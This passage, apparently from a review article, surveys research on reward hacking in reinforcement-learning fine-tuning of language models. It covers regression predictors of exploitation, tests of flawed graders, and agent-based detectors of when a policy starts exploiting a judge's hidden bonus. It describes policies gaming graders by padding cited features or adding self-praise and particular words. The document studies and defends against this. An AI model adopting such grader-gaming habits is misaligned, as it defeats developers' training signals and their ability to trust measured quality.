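Scores moved in the pattern that counts as exploitation in 7.4% of the comparisons on individual prompts at β = 0.001 and 9.4% at β = 0.03, although the average scores never did at either setting.

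Abahana fitted a logistic regression to predict exploitation from measurements of the earlier checkpoint in each pair. These were the reward, both judges' scores and their disagreement, the reward model's uncertainty, approximate KL, and the reply's length, diversity and repetition. The area under the ROC curve was 0.821, so the regression ranked a random case of exploitation above a random case without it about 82% of the time.

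The model would be less useful in practice than that result suggests, because only 6.6% of the test comparisons were exploitation. It caught 79% of them (about 30 of 38), but only 17% of its alarms were correct, with about 150 false alarms. Abahana suggests using such a model to decide which prompts and checkpoints to examine more closely, which seems reasonable.

KL contributed little to this model. The strongest predictor was the Anthropic judge's earlier score, with a standardised coefficient of 0.96. KL's coefficient was −0.28, so a higher KL predicted slightly less exploitation when the other measurements were held fixed. KL was the second most important predictor in a random forest, which had a similar area under the curve, but the forest's alarms caught only about 11% of cases.

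Regression to the mean could explain part of the result. A reply that the judge overrated by chance is likely to get a lower judge score next time, and one that the reward model underrated by chance is likely to get a higher reward. The logistic regression fits this pattern, since a high earlier judge score and a low earlier reward both predicted exploitation.

The test was also easier than predicting exploitation in a new run. Abahana split the comparisons at random, so the same 64 prompts could appear in both the training and test data. In 39% of comparisons, neither score changed. Many of these came from DPO and the starting models, which had no cases of exploitation, so a model could gain accuracy just by recognising those settings. The model also needed the judges' scores as inputs, so it couldn't replace a reference evaluator.

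### Testing the grader before training

A developer can also look for the grader's errors directly. *RubricRobustness*, a tool for testing AI judges that use rubrics, damages answers that a judge has already scored by reversing the meaning of statements, removing parts or adding irrelevant text. The judge's score should fall. If it doesn't, a policy could earn the same reward by writing answers with those faults.

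In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors found before training predict what happens during it. In their task, a 4-billion-parameter model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action, such as an AI agent's use of a tool. Each situation has ten features, and there are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can find every minimal set of features that guarantees the decision and compute the true score of every response exactly.

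The true score combines precision P, the share of cited features that belong to such a set, and recall R, the largest share of any one set that the response cites:

true score = 2PR / (P + R)

The score also includes small penalties for excessive length and a wrong decision. In one run, a late response cited eight features when only three determined the decision. If those three are the only minimal sufficient set, precision is 3/8, recall is 1 and the score is 0.55. A grader that checks only whether the cited features are sufficient would give this response full marks, because adding features can't make a sufficient set insufficient.

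Before training, the researchers tested each flawed grader on pairs of explanations with known true scores. Some of the explanations were padded, incomplete or irrelevant. The selection error is the share of pairs in which the grader preferred the worse explanation, with each tie counting as half an error. The researchers then trained the model against each grader for 150 steps, while the exact program scored every response. The true score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs.

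| Grader used in training | Selection error before training | Steps without a learning signal | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact program | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Treats similar features as the same | 0.030 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Rewards recall only | 0.132 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Rewards sufficiency only | 0.208 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
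| Checks the decision only | 0.504 | 137 | 0.714 |

With the sufficiency grader, one run ended with a proxy score of 0.940 on test problems, while the true score had fallen to 0.667. The policy cited more features but its responses became slightly shorter, so counting cited features would have revealed the exploit, but checking response length would not have.

The grader that checked only the decision had by far the largest selection error, but it did less damage than several others. It soon gave every response full marks, which left the policy with nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore fitted the formula

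damage ≈ c · s · u

where damage is the loss of true score compared with training on the exact program, s is the selection error, and u is the share of steps in which responses to the same prompt received different scores. For graders that were too generous on average, c was 1.81, while for those that were too harsh it was 0.77. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.5, the predicted damage is 0.18 for a generous grader and 0.08 for a harsh one. Generous graders probably do more damage because they reward a specific bad habit that the policy can learn, while harsh ones mostly fail to reward good responses.

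The researchers fitted this formula after the original runs, so its close match with them is not a successful prediction. They then repeated the experiment with different software and hardware, and with two base models. In all ten repeat runs, the sufficiency grader led to a lower true score than the exact program did, and generous graders again lowered the score more for the same selection error. But the sufficiency grader lowered it by only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. So the test seems useful for identifying risky graders, but not for predicting how much quality will fall.

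The test also measured a selection error of only 0.09 for an AI judge that gave overly high scores at the start of training. The policy trained with this judge had a true score of 0.865, about the same as with the exact program, although the researchers had expected it to exploit the judge. This was a single run, but it suggests that a judge's ranking of responses matters more than whether its scores are too high.

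Selection error is essentially one minus accuracy on comparisons, and that accuracy predicted exploitation poorly for other graders. Selection error probably did better here because the test pairs included faults that training might encourage. But someone has to think of each fault in advance, and few people would have thought to test a story grader for overuse of the word "galactic".

Even an exact score can hide an exploit when it combines several qualities. On real access policies that the trained models had never seen, the model trained with the sufficiency grader still cited almost every feature, which gave it a recall of 0.965 but a precision of 0.702, tied for the lowest. Yet its combined score of 0.779 was the highest of any model. A developer would have had to check precision separately to see the problem.

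### Detecting when exploitation begins

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tested a set of six detectors on agents in video games, simulated robots and other small environments, not on language models. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes. Overall, 78.4% of the detectors' alarms were correct (precision), and the detectors caught 81.7% of the episodes with exploitation (recall).

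These figures are hard to apply to preference-based fine-tuning because some of the detectors require the true reward. One raises an alarm when the correlation between proxy and true reward falls by more than 0.5. Another uses a KL threshold of 0.3, but it compares the current ratio of proxy to true reward with the normal ratio, not one policy with another. A developer who could measure true reward throughout training would have little need for either detector. Shihab and colleagues later extended the work to language models in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*.

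CHERRL, the testbed in which Wang and colleagues add a hidden bonus to a judge's score, allows a more relevant test. The researchers know which feature earns the bonus, so they can estimate when the policy begins to exploit it. The average bonus must reach a threshold between 0.08 and 0.12, which means that roughly 16% to 24% of responses earn it. At the same time, the feature's share of the highest-scoring responses must reach a threshold between 15% and 30%. The researchers try 12 combinations of these thresholds, which gives a range of possible starting points.

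Their detector is a language model agent that has the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores from a run, but not the bonus. It compares early and late responses, proposes a habit the policy may have learned, and writes programs to count how often the habit appears. It then narrows down when the habit became common.

Wang and colleagues compared it with a general coding agent and with a simpler monitor that reads three responses, including their written reasoning, from each of 16 evenly spaced training steps. All three used Qwen3.5-plus. The table shows each one's estimate of the training step at which exploitation began.

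| Task and feature that earned the bonus | Estimated start | Detection agent | Coding agent | Simpler monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478–492 | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| Instructions, particular words | 115–161 | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301–443 | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Medicine, particular words | 91–95 | 86 | 96 | missed |
| Medicine, tone | 68–79 | 75 | 91 | missed |
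| Medicine, self-praise | 460–466 | 454 | 474 | missed |

The detection agent was off from the most common estimate in each range by an average of 20 steps, and the coding agent by 33. The simpler monitor missed all three medical runs, even when it was also given the training scores. This makes sense because a closing phrase or a line of self-praise can look harmless in one response and become suspicious only when the policy starts using it everywhere.

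The agent needs no measure of true quality, which is a major advantage over most alternatives. But in this test it had records of the whole run, including late responses in which the habit was obvious. The results therefore show that it can find, after a run, when exploitation began, but not that it would have raised an alarm at the time.

The comparison also left out the two CHERRL runs without exploitation, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. Each run had only one planted preference, which probably makes the resulting habit easier to identify than a mixture of smaller ones.

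CHERRL would be a good place to test reference KL as a detector. Researchers could choose a KL threshold using some of the runs, then measure how early or late it raises an alarm in the rest, including runs without exploitation. None of the detectors in Wang and colleagues' comparison uses KL. No published study seems to report the false alarms and missed cases of reference KL alongside those of other detectors.
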